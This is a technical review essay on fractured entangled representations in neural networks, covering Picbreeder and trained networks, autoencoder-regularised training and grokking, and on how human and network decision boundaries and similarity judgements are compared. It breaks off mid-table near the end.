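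Entanglement means that unrelated things interfere with each other. Let e be the pattern of the eyes and m the pattern of the mouth. A network with hidden activities (e, m) and readout weights (1, 1) draws e + m, and so does a network with hidden activities (e + 2m, m) and readout weights (1, −1). Raising the first readout weight by 10% brightens only the eyes in the first network. In the second, it gives 1.1e + 1.2m, so the mouth brightens as well.

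A fractured entangled representation (FER) duplicates a single concept across separate mechanisms and mixes different concepts together. A unified factored representation (UFR) represents each concept once and keeps it separate from the others. Kumar and colleagues treat UFR as an ideal that the bred networks approach. Their FER hypothesis is that training a network toward a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce FER, and that large models may have it too. For example, a language model might use one mechanism to count bricks and another to count apples.

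FER does no harm as long as the network only has to produce the same skull. It should cause problems when someone trains the network further, because that also changes the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which two representations agree on the observed data but disagree under intervention.

### Could the order be hidden?

A change of axes can scramble hidden activities without affecting the output, as the plain and mixed networks showed. The trained skull network might therefore contain well-organised features that do not line up with individual units.

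To check this, Kumar and colleagues plotted each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most, and saw only slightly more order. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways while the trained one still produced distortions. Networks with only ReLU units had disorderly patterns too, so the unusual activation functions did not cause the disorder.

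Any weighted sum of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so if some change of axes made all of a layer's features symmetrical, its individual units would be symmetrical too. The trained network has lopsided units, so its layers contain lopsided features whichever axes one uses.

A network could still have a clean set of features mixed with clutter that later layers remove. The ReLU skull network looked somewhat like this. Its units showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the end of the network.

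The same fact about sums explains part of the weight-sweep result. If every input to a layer is symmetrical, changing the later weights cannot make the picture lopsided. The hidden patterns and the sweeps are therefore not independent evidence.

### What the breeding process selected

A weight sweep also closely resembles what Picbreeder did. The software changed weights at random, people chose the pictures they liked, and the networks behind those pictures produced the next generation. A line of networks was more likely to continue if changing its weights kept producing interesting pictures. Human selection therefore favoured the property that the sweeps measure, while ordinary training did not select for it.

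The bred networks were also rare successes. Kumar and colleagues compare notable Picbreeder images to needles in a haystack, since most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs. The comparison shows that a much more orderly network can produce the same picture, and that these training runs did not find one. It doesn't show that breeding generally produces better representations.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the human role in the process by replacing Picbreeder's users with AI agents that can interpret images. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the agents chose published images to start from, evolved new ones and published their favourites. Their results differed clearly from those of human users, which suggests that who chooses matters. However, the researchers compared the pictures and their ancestries,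 and an orderly ancestry doesn't guarantee orderly hidden units. Akarsh Kumar, the lead author of the FER paper, also worked on this study.

Human choice is only one difference between the two histories, since the bred networks also started small and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as targets and no human selection. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target may cause FER even without gradient descent, although extra size is only indirect evidence of FER.

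The gradient-descent runs also lacked pressures that could have narrowed the range of solutions. Every step used all the pixels, so sampling added no randomness, and the training description mentions no weight decay. Braun and colleagues found that small weights and robustness to weight noise can determine the hidden geometry of linear networks. Retraining the skull network with weight decay and noise would show whether they also produce more order here.

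### Measuring order without judging by eye

Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures in detail and judged the structure by eye. They printed a selection of sweeps, aiming to show each method at its best while keeping the examples representative, and published the full set online. They also cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues that found similar structure in many other Picbreeder networks.

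Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, who share no authors with the FER paper, replaced the human eye with a vision-language model. They add a small amount to one non-zero weight at a time, redraw the picture and ask the model whether it still shows, for example, a skull. The score is

compositional score = weights that pass / all non-zero weights

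They used it to study whether gradient descent could find more orderly solutions. In one experiment, they kept the wiring of a bred network, randomised its weights and retrained it with Adam. Some of the order returned, including many symmetrical units. Wiring therefore accounts for part of the difference, but the result depended on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues had tried to train the skull's original architecture three times, and every run got stuck before reproducing the picture.

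Do and colleagues also started from a dense trained network and looked for units with nearly the same pattern. They removed one unit from each similar pair, trained the remaining network further and repeated the process. In one case, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The new method scored above zero on all three, so the scores depended on which connections remained.

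The score also depended on depth, peaking at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture. The method produced some order for images from outside Picbreeder too, though less for scenes with busy backgrounds. Conventional gradient descent can therefore produce more structure than the original comparison suggests, given the right depth and pruning.

The mathematical explanation for this is less convincing. Do and colleagues argue that orderly solutions make up nearly all the low-error solutions at the best width and depth, and a vanishing share in wider networks. Take a picture that needs three building blocks with two inputs each. Their rules give a best depth of two layers and a minimum width of six units, and their formula limits the orderly share to

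(6 × 5 × 4) / 6³ ≈ 56%

With 24 units per layer, the limit rises to 88%. The formula gives a limit that falls as networks get deeper, but it supports neither claim at the supposed best depth.

The score also has a weakness, because it measures how well the picture survives small weight changes, not whether the picture's parts have separate controls. A weight that does nothing scores as well as one that neatly opens the mouth. Rescaling a network's layers could also change the score without making the network any more or less organised, because it changes the network's sensitivity to weight noise but not its function.

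Another possible measure is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kevin Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis applies it to the patterns of hidden units. A low value would indicate smooth patterns, but smoothness cannot reveal that the network has stored the same thing twice, because the spike for the left eye in the split formula is as smooth as the spike for the right.

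### Training for compressible activity

Sheppard and colleagues tried to train networks to have more orderly internal structure by adding a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO). The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. The main network is trained to perform its task while keeping its hidden activity easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both this paper and the FER paper, so this work is not an independent test of the hypothesis.

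Let r_k be the pattern of hidden unit k over n inputs, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let r̂_k be the autoencoder's reconstruction. With K hidden units, the main network minimises

total loss = task loss + λ(t) × (1/Kn) Σ ‖r̂_k − r_k‖²

The rescaling stops the network from lowering the second term by shrinking its activities. The weight λ(t) starts at zero and rises gradually, so the network can begin learning the task first. The autoencoder trains in a separate step, using only the parts of the activity it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all the activity, it could learn to reproduce the irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to remove them.

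For the butterfly, the autoencoder had to compress each unit's pattern of 65,536 values into two numbers, with extra information about the unit's layer and activation function. Another version compressed the activity of a whole layer at one pixel into four numbers. Both versions produced more symmetrical patterns than ordinary training, and units in the second version often showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random seed. The networks' outputs nearly matched the target, but the extra order came with a slightly less accurate drawing of the butterfly's small body.

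The version that compressed individual units also produced many near-duplicates. Copies of a regular pattern are easy to compress, so this loss favors regularity without requiring the network to represent each concept only once. The butterfly is better evidence that gradient descent can produce regular hidden patterns than that it can produce a UFR.

### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues tested whether regular activity helps with learning by training a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, 1/2 equals 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems. They trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest every 1,000 steps.

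Networks often fit the training half of such a task quickly but solve the held-out half only much later, a pattern called grokking. The median run over eight seeds took 98,000 steps to reach 99% validation accuracy with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the best UFO.

The table shows the median number of steps for each version. The columns compare an autoencoder trained only on its best reconstructions, one trained on all of them and one that kept its random starting weights. Attention weights control how much the network draws on each part of the input.

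| What the autoencoder compressed | Best reconstructions | All reconstructions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | No median (1 of 8 runs succeeded) |
| One hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

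An autoencoder that had learned nothing still reduced the median to 33,000 or 41,000 steps when it compressed whole layers. Some of the benefit therefore comes from forcing activity through a narrow bottleneck, regardless of what the autoencoder has learned. Training it only on its best reconstructions improved the result further in every version.

The comparison counts steps, so it leaves out the extra computation needed to run and train the autoencoder at each step with a UFO. The researchers tuned the UFO settings by trial and error but used a single value of weight decay, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of the eight UFO runs failed to reach 99% within four million steps.

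Both kinds of network usually solved the task eventually. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding compressible activity can speed up learning on this problem. It does not show that the final UFO networks are better organised than the ordinary ones after grokking, or that they would be easier to teach something new.

### The case for optimism

Kumar and colleagues use the term representational optimism for the belief that good representations develop on their own as models get more data and computing power. The skull is a poor test of this belief. Its network is trained on every pixel of one picture and never has to draw another skull, so it can learn the left and right sides separately without increasing its error. A large model has to handle far more cases than it can store individually, so reusing a general rule saves capacity.

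Grokking fits this argument. Sheppard and colleagues describe earlier work by Neel Nanda and others in which regular structure formed gradually inside a transformer learning modular addition, well before its validation accuracy rose. Larger language models also appear to be more consistent. In three trials each, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed to add up chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such problems right whatever the objects were.

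Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured representation, and suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more. Do and colleagues fitted one network to three images in a small related experiment and found that the clear structure disappeared, even with their pruning method. Three images may be too few for the network to benefit from sharing structure between them.

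Different networks can learn similar representations without those representations being good. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve. If that holds across different designs and data, the structure of the world probably shapes representations more than accidents of training do, which is a reason for optimism. But Shah and colleagues' networks consistently relied on the same simple feature and ignored dozens of other useful ones.

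The most direct evidence for optimism comes from looking inside large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers a working hypothesis that individual units are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. After making standard improvements to the design of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, he found 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. He also examined units in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting strong positive and strong negative activity as separate roles. He estimates that about 90% of these roles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

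Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to units that come to detect additional, related features during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". The features such a unit detects seem unrelated only to someone who hasn't seen how it developed.

These findings count against widespread entanglement, but they are much less informative about fracture. In the split formula, one unit draws the left eye and the other draws the right. Each has only one function and is easy to interpret, yet the network stores the position of the eyes twice. An audit that examines units one at a time would find no problem. Detecting fracture requires checking whether different units perform the same function in different contexts.

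Some researchers also doubt the broader conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters accepts much of the evidence but points out that interpretability is also meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a unit may function differently than it does on common text.

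### Do large models have the same problem?

Most of the evidence for FER in large models comes from inconsistent behaviour. Kumar and colleagues report that in April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed the same task with words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5's instruction-following performance fell by 18.3% after prompt changes that preserved the meaning.

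Such failures are consistent with FER, but they have other explanations. A model could have a single, well-organised concept of a thumb and still draw ape hands badly because it was trained on fewer pictures of them. Unlike in the skull example, the model's outputs here are wrong. The skull networks show that bad structure can exist behind correct outputs, so fixing these errors would not prove that the structure had improved.

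Evidence from inside models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, such as one for a particular move next to two particular occupied squares. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies that found orderly patterns of activity for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics cleanly and rarely covered ones in fragments. If so, the question of whether a whole model has FER is too broad.

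The hypothesis makes a prediction that researchers could test on a large model. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that uses separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, so that improving one does not improve the other. Researchers could teach a model a new arithmetic method using only calculus problems, then test it on physics problems. If the model used the method there too, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned that the method was only for calculus.

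## Do people and networks draw the same boundaries?

Researchers can map a person's decision boundary much as they map a network's, by choosing inputs and recording the labels. But a person can label only a few hundred inputs in a session and may label the same input differently on different occasions, so the resulting boundary is a rough estimate.

### Measuring a person's boundary

The simplest case has one feature. Suppose people learn to sort striped patches into classes A and B by the angle of the stripes. A researcher shows each angle many times, counts how often a person answers B, and fits a curve such as

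P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − c)/s))

The boundary is c, the angle at which the person chooses each class half the time, and s measures how gradually the answers change. If c is 45 degrees and s is 5, the person answers B 73% of the time at 50 degrees and 88% of the time at 55. With twenty answers at one angle near the boundary, the share of B answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it helps to fit the curve to all the angles together.

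When stimuli vary in two features, researchers usually fit a line as the boundary. *Dissociation of category-learning systems via brain potentials* used patches whose stripes varied in thickness and angle. On a plot with thickness on the horizontal axis and angle on the vertical axis, a person who attends only to thickness has a vertical boundary, one who attends only to angle has a horizontal boundary, and one who combines them has a diagonal boundary. The researchers fitted all three to each block of 80 answers and compared the fits. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* adds a model of someone who answers at random, so that guessing isn't mistaken for using a boundary.

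Psychologists infer a person's strategy from the boundary that best fits their responses. According to *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, decades of research link vertical and horizontal boundaries to one-feature rules. People who learn by practice, without an explicit rule, tend to have boundaries close to the best one for the task, even if it is diagonal or curved.

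The method can only find shapes that the researchers thought to fit. Fitting three straight lines to eighty answers could not reveal islands like those in the language models' plots, which took 2,500 queries each.

### Rules, prototypes and stored examples

*Toward a dual-learning systems model of speech category learning* describes the three models of human categorisation that dominated until the early 1990s. In a prototype model, a person compares the stimulus with a typical member of each category, and in an exemplar model, with every remembered member. In a decision-bound model, which F. Gregory Ashby and colleagues developed in the 1980s, the person learns which response goes with each region of the stimulus space. Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley added a rule-plus-exception model in 1994, in which people learn a simple rule and memorise its exceptions.

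These accounts can disagree about a single stimulus. Suppose class A has examples at 1, 2, 3 and 9 on one feature, and class B has examples at 6, 7 and 8. The class averages are 3.75 and 7, so a prototype model labels a new stimulus at 9 as B. If similarity in the exemplar model falls with distance d as e^(−d), the new stimulus has a total similarity of about 1.00 to the A examples and 0.55 to the B examples, so the model labels it A about 64% of the time. A person who had learned the rule "low values are A, except 9" would also label it A.

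The accounts agree on other data, such as the categories in *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*. For these categories, a model of what each category's members have in common leads to the same ideal boundary as a model of the line between categories.

*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) fit the same models to the answers of Claude 2, an early language model, and found that its choices were purely exemplar-based. That fits the later finding that Claude Opus 4.6 labels points much as distance-based classifiers do.

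In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested which categories people find easy to learn. They took eight stimuli with three two-valued features and divided them into two classes of four in six ways. Type 1 depends on one feature, and Type 2 is XOR on two features. Types 3 to 5 combine a one-feature rule with exceptions, and Type 6 requires memorising every stimulus. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses data from a later version by Nosofsky and colleagues, in which 120 people took part and 40 attempted each type. Participants continued until they made no errors in four consecutive runs of eight trials or reached 400 trials.

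People typically learn Type 2 faster than Type 4, in which the class depends on which value is more common among the three features. A flat boundary can solve Type 4 but not Type 2, which is an XOR task, so the tasks people find simple are not always the ones that suit a linear classifier.

### Learning simple functions first

Networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, tested whether people also do this on the same task. They asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad, using wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Each person saw all eight possible bees in each of 48 blocks and got feedback after every answer. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but could not classify every bee correctly.

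The researchers trained a network with 20 hidden ReLU units on the same labels, with each bee written as three zeros or ones. They measured the complexity of the learned function f by its sensitivity, which for a stimulus x is the number of features whose change would flip the label:

s(f, x) = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x with feature j flipped)]

The average sensitivity over the eight stimuli is 0 for a function that always gives the same answer, 1 for a one-feature rule, 1.5 for the majority rule in Type 4, and 2 for XOR on two features.

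Researchers can read the network's decision function directly from its outputs, but they have to infer a person's, and random guesses at the start of learning can look like a very complex rule. Rubruck and Zhang's team therefore fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's answers. In this model, a person switches between a few decision functions, each of which sets the probability that they call each bee good. The team used the model to estimate which function the person was using on every trial.

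Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks. Both also learned a bee faster when every useful one-feature rule classified it correctly than when at least one of those rules misclassified it.

This is good evidence of a shared trend, but it doesn't show that people and networks pass through the same functions. Two learners could start with rules about different features and both move to more complex rules. Sensitivity also cannot fully explain what people find difficult, since people usually learn XOR faster than the majority rule even though XOR has higher sensitivity.

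The early rule still affected people's later choices. After learning, they classified bees with one feature hidden and received no feedback. Among 20 people who had mastered a task where any of the three features could have supplied the first rule, the more a person had relied on a feature while learning, the more they relied on it for the incomplete bees. Rubruck and colleagues report this test only for people, so it does not show whether the networks would have generalised the same way.

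### Language models and logical rules

The Brown University researchers Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman compared people with language models on 112 more varied rules in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The human data came from a 2016 study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues. People saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and had to work out which ones a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" described. After each set they saw the correct answers. The language models received written descriptions of the same objects, along with the correct labels for earlier sets.

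Each rule came with 25 sets, or about 75 objects in total. On the last quarter of them, people averaged 83.5% accuracy, Gemma 7B 84.0% and GPT-4 81.3%. GPT-4 did better than people on rules that combine an object's own features, such as "circle or blue" (98.7% vs. 93.2%), but worse on rules that depend on the other objects in the set, such as "the only blue object" (73.7% vs. 79.2%).

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. The researchers therefore compared, for each object, the probability that a model gave to "True" with the share of people who chose that object. An earlier study had found that GPT-4's answers explained only about 42% of the variation in people's answers.

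### Images between two digits

Test images with a clear label are poorly suited to comparing boundaries, because people and accurate networks mostly agree on them. In *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary*, Vlaar (2021) instead used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that resemble its training data, to make images that change gradually from one handwritten digit to another. Volunteers and several kinds of network then labelled these images.

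Networks with the same accuracy on the MNIST test set behaved differently on these images. More accurate networks misclassified fewer of them, and their predictions on the images that people found difficult varied less from one training run to the next.

Consistency between copies of a network is not always desirable. Suppose half of the volunteers read an image as a 4 and half as a 9. If ten copies of a network all answer 4, they are consistent but give no sign that the image is ambiguous. If five answer 4 and five answer 9, they reproduce the human split, but the answer a user gets depends on the random seed. Vlaar concludes that researchers need to decide how networks should treat images that could belong to several classes.

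### Images that make networks disagree

A more direct approach is to find inputs on which two models disagree and ask people to label them. Take the vertical line x₁ = 0 and the tilted line x₁ = 0.9x₂ from the earlier example. The point (0.4, 0.8) lies to the right of the vertical line, in class B, but to the left of the tilted one, in class A, so a person's label for it contradicts one of the two classifiers. Both classifiers give the same labels to points in the rectangles, so those points can't distinguish them, no matter how many of the points people label.

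Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied this idea to images. To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the score

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability model A gives to the presence of a 7. If model A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while model B gives 0.15 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other. The researchers counted images with a score of at least 0.75 as controversial.

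The study compared nine digit classifiers, which form 36 pairs. Thirty people saw 20 controversial images for each pair, 720 in all, mixed with 100 ordinary MNIST test images. For every image, each person rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, so they could report several digits or none. Each model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people.

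The best model was Analysis by Synthesis, a generative classifier, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the input. Most of the others were discriminative models, which learn only to tell the digits apart. When two discriminative networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so neither network matched them. When a discriminative network disagreed with the generative model, people almost always saw the digit the generative model predicted.

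The ranking changed on the ordinary test images alone, where the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. It also depends on which models are compared, because they determine which controversial images are made.

A second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, seven models and 60 people. The model that best predicted people's answers was again one that learned the distribution of images as well as their labels, though a discriminative network again did best on ordinary photographs. In both experiments, the average of other people's answers predicted a person's answers better than any model did.

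Golan and colleagues give an example of how a more accurate network can be less like people. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that detects traces of the camera could separate pets from wild animals very accurately, using a feature that people can't see.

### Images made at a network's boundary

Controversial images made from noise often look like noise. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, kept their images closer to real handwriting by using a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, they nudged the image toward a boundary. In one version, they sought images for which a single network gave two digits equal probability, and in another, they sought images that two networks confidently classified as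 different digits.

The researchers recruited 400 people to label 20,000 images and excluded 154 who failed attention checks. This left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of answers named either of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%. An image that five people labeled 3 and one labeled 7 would meet that standard, so a success need not divide people evenly.

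Networks can learn from people's answers where people hesitate. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are evenly spread. For VGG, the rank correlation between the network's entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. On average across the networks in the study, this training raised accuracy at predicting people's answers to the new images by about 20% but hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary MNIST test.

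The answers offered to people also affect such comparisons. People in this experiment had to name a digit from 0 to 9, whereas those who rated controversial images could reject all ten digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that measured agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on the available answers, the choice of images and other details of the design. When the researchers controlled for these, agreement fell to near chance.

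### When people disagree

A group's answers can split evenly at points that are on no member's boundary. Suppose half the group answers B when x₁ is positive, and the other half answers B when x₂ is positive. Everyone agrees in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane, and the group splits evenly throughout the other two, so the even split covers half the plane instead of a line. A straight boundary fitted to the pooled answers would be the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, which no member uses.

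Even with one feature, pooled answers can hide how sharp each person's boundary is. If three people have sharp boundaries at 40, 45 and 50 degrees, their combined answers change gradually around 45. Three people who all have a boundary at 45 but answer inconsistently near it would produce a similar curve. Showing each person the same stimulus several times distinguishes the two cases, because people with sharp boundaries would give the same answer each time.

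Wei and colleagues found evidence that some disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Networks trained on each person's answers predicted 241 of the 246 people better than the network trained on the group did, by about 5% on average. In a follow-up, 18 people each labelled about 500 images. The researchers fitted a network to each person and made images that should lead two particular people to give different answers. The new images split the pairs between the two intended digits only 3 percentage points more often than the original images did. But when a pair did split, the share of cases in which each person gave the predicted answer rose by about 12%, whereas random slips would have made it unpredictable which person would give which answer.

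A related study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), collected 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 face images with uncertain expressions. It also proposes that boundaries differ from person to person.

For these reasons, the share of people who choose each label is a better target for a network than one line. If 60% of people call an image a 3 and 40% call it a 5, and q is the probability the network gives to 3, training can minimise

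−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. Training on the majority label alone would keep pushing q toward 1, as if the image were a perfect 3.

The Brown researchers trained two copies of Gemma 7B on their logical rules, one to match the share of people who gave each answer and the other to give the correct answers. On new lists of objects, the copy trained on correct answers was 92.7% accurate in the last quarter but explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. The copy trained on people's answers was less accurate but explained 84.8%. It also fitted people's answers better than a leading model built from logical operations and probabilities.

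The improvement carried over to 20 rules left out of training, though many of them had parts in common with the training rules. Training barely helped with a rule about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the other rules used. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Jake Russin, who was not involved in the study, cautions that language models learn by predicting human language, so a match may come from imitation instead of shared principles.

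Estimating how people's answers are spread requires enough people per image. For an image that divides people evenly between two labels, the standard error of the measured share choosing either label is about 20 percentage points with six people and 11 with the 22 or so who labelled each list of shapes. Golan and colleagues suggest training several copies of each network and treating each copy as one individual, so that researchers can compare the variation among networks with the variation among people.

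### Moons, circles and spirals

No published study appears to have compared people and networks directly on two moons, concentric circles or two spirals. The nearest human experiment, *Humans Learn Using Manifolds, Reluctantly* (Rogers, Kalish and colleagues, 2010), tested whether people would assign labels by following a manifold, such as a curved band, formed by unlabelled examples. People strongly preferred a straight boundary based on one feature, but the researchers could encourage them to follow the manifold instead.

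Another close case uses straight boundaries. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* trained networks on pictures of trees from an earlier study of people. The trees varied in how many branches and leaves they had, and one task depended only on the branches and the other only on the leaves. An ordinary network that learned one task after the other treated the first as if it were the second. Mixing the tasks during training, or adding a second learning rule, gave accurate boundaries for both.

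To compare people and networks directly on the two moons dataset, researchers would have to choose how to show people the data. On a scatterplot, people could see both crescents at once and continue the curves by eye. Researchers could instead show the points one at a time as striped patches, with stripe thickness and angle as the coordinates. People would then have to learn the pattern from memory, which is closer to what a network does.

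Rotating the moons by 45 degrees would then be a useful test. If a network is trained by plain gradient descent from initial weights that favour no direction, its boundary should on average rotate with the data. People prefer boundaries that depend on thickness alone or angle alone, so their boundaries would probably change shape as well.

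## Can agreement with people show that a model's internal structure is human-like?

Calling a model human-like can mean three things. The model may label inputs as people do, the distances between its internal representations may match people's judgements of similarity, or its hidden activity may match brain recordings. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

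To show that a model labels as people do, researchers need people's labels for inputs on which accurate models disagree, such as controversial digits. Even a complete match would show only that its boundary is human-like, because networks with the same boundary can have very different hidden activity. To test whether a hidden layer represents similarity as people do, researchers need people's judgements of how alike things are to compare with distances in that layer. To compare a model with a brain, they need recordings from a person or animal viewing the same images given to the network.

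Similarity judgements can reveal differences between networks that assign the same labels. The plain and mixed networks from the earlier example both compute x₁ − x₂, but their hidden activities are (x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, x₂). Among the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the odd one out for the plain network is (0, 1), because the other two have the most similar activities, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. For the mixed network it is (1, −1), because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the most similar pair. A person who picked either of these odd ones out would agree with only one of the networks, although both label every input identically.

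### Twenty models and 4.5 million judgements

The largest collection of such answers is the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, in which people looked at photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the one that differed most. Avitan and Golan (2025) used it in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* to ask whether the model that best predicts people's choices also has the representation most like theirs.

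Let each row of X hold a model's hidden activities for one photograph. The similarities between photographs are then

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

If W leaves the activities unchanged, S describes the model as its makers trained it. Researchers can instead fit W to people's answers, which lets them stretch, rotate and mix the model's features. The probability that image a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

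P(a) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

where T sets how variable the answers are. With a full matrix W, several models predicted human choices almost as well as people's own inconsistency allows, and no single model was significantly better than the rest.

With real data, nobody knows which model is right. Avitan and Golan therefore created data for which they did know:

1. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements.
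2. They adjusted T so that each model's simulated answers varied as much as people's. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, one person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.
3. They picked one model and drew simulated answers from it.
4. They fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch and tested them on new images.
5. They checked whether the best predictor was the model that had produced the answers.

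They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data. Guessing would have picked the right model 5% of the time.

| What the test had to identify | Simulated training judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 models | Thousands | Below 20% |
| One of 20 models | 100,000 | Below 50% |
| One of 20 models | 4.2 million | Just below 80% |
| One of 30 models | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| The model's type of training (three types) | 4.2 million | 73.7% |

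Distinguishing convolutional networks from vision transformers was no easier, with a success rate of 70.3%.

The toy networks show why fitting has this effect. Subtracting the mixed network's second activity from its first gives (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, so a suitable W turns its activities into those of the plain network. If people's similarity judgements follow the plain network, fitting W makes the mixed network's predictions perfect and removes the only difference between the two networks. Testing on new images doesn't distinguish them either, because the corrected network also predicts people's judgements of those images correctly.

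A full matrix for a layer of 1,000 units has a million adjustable numbers, but that doesn't fully explain why models were misidentified, since recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 features. The models hardest to identify tended to be those whose geometry the fit had changed most and those whose fitted activity varied in many directions. Four of the 20 models had an average rank worse than second at predicting answers they had themselves produced. When the wrong model won, it was most often a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

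Restricting W made the right model easier to identify but lowered predictive accuracy. A researcher who chooses the fitting method by predictive accuracy alone will therefore pick the one that is worst at telling models apart.

A success rate near 80% is still far above chance, so winning such a contest is some evidence for a model. But the simulation was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, and no candidate is known to work as a person's mind does. Avitan and Golan recommend using less flexible fits and images designed to make models disagree, as Golan had done earlier with digits. Their results cover one behavioural task and do not show how severe the problem is for brain recordings.

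### Predicting neurons from models, and models from neurons

Comparisons between models and brains usually rely on forward predictivity. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a model's units to each recorded neuron, then measure how well the sum predicts the neuron's responses to new images. Reverse predictivity measures how well the recorded neurons predict the responses of each of the model's units.

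Suppose a brain had only two neurons, with responses x₁ and x₂, and these features varied independently and by the same amount. Three networks that all draw the boundary x₁ = x₂ would then have these scores:

| Network | Hidden activities | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | 100% | 100% |
| Difference | x₁ − x₂ | 50% | 100% |
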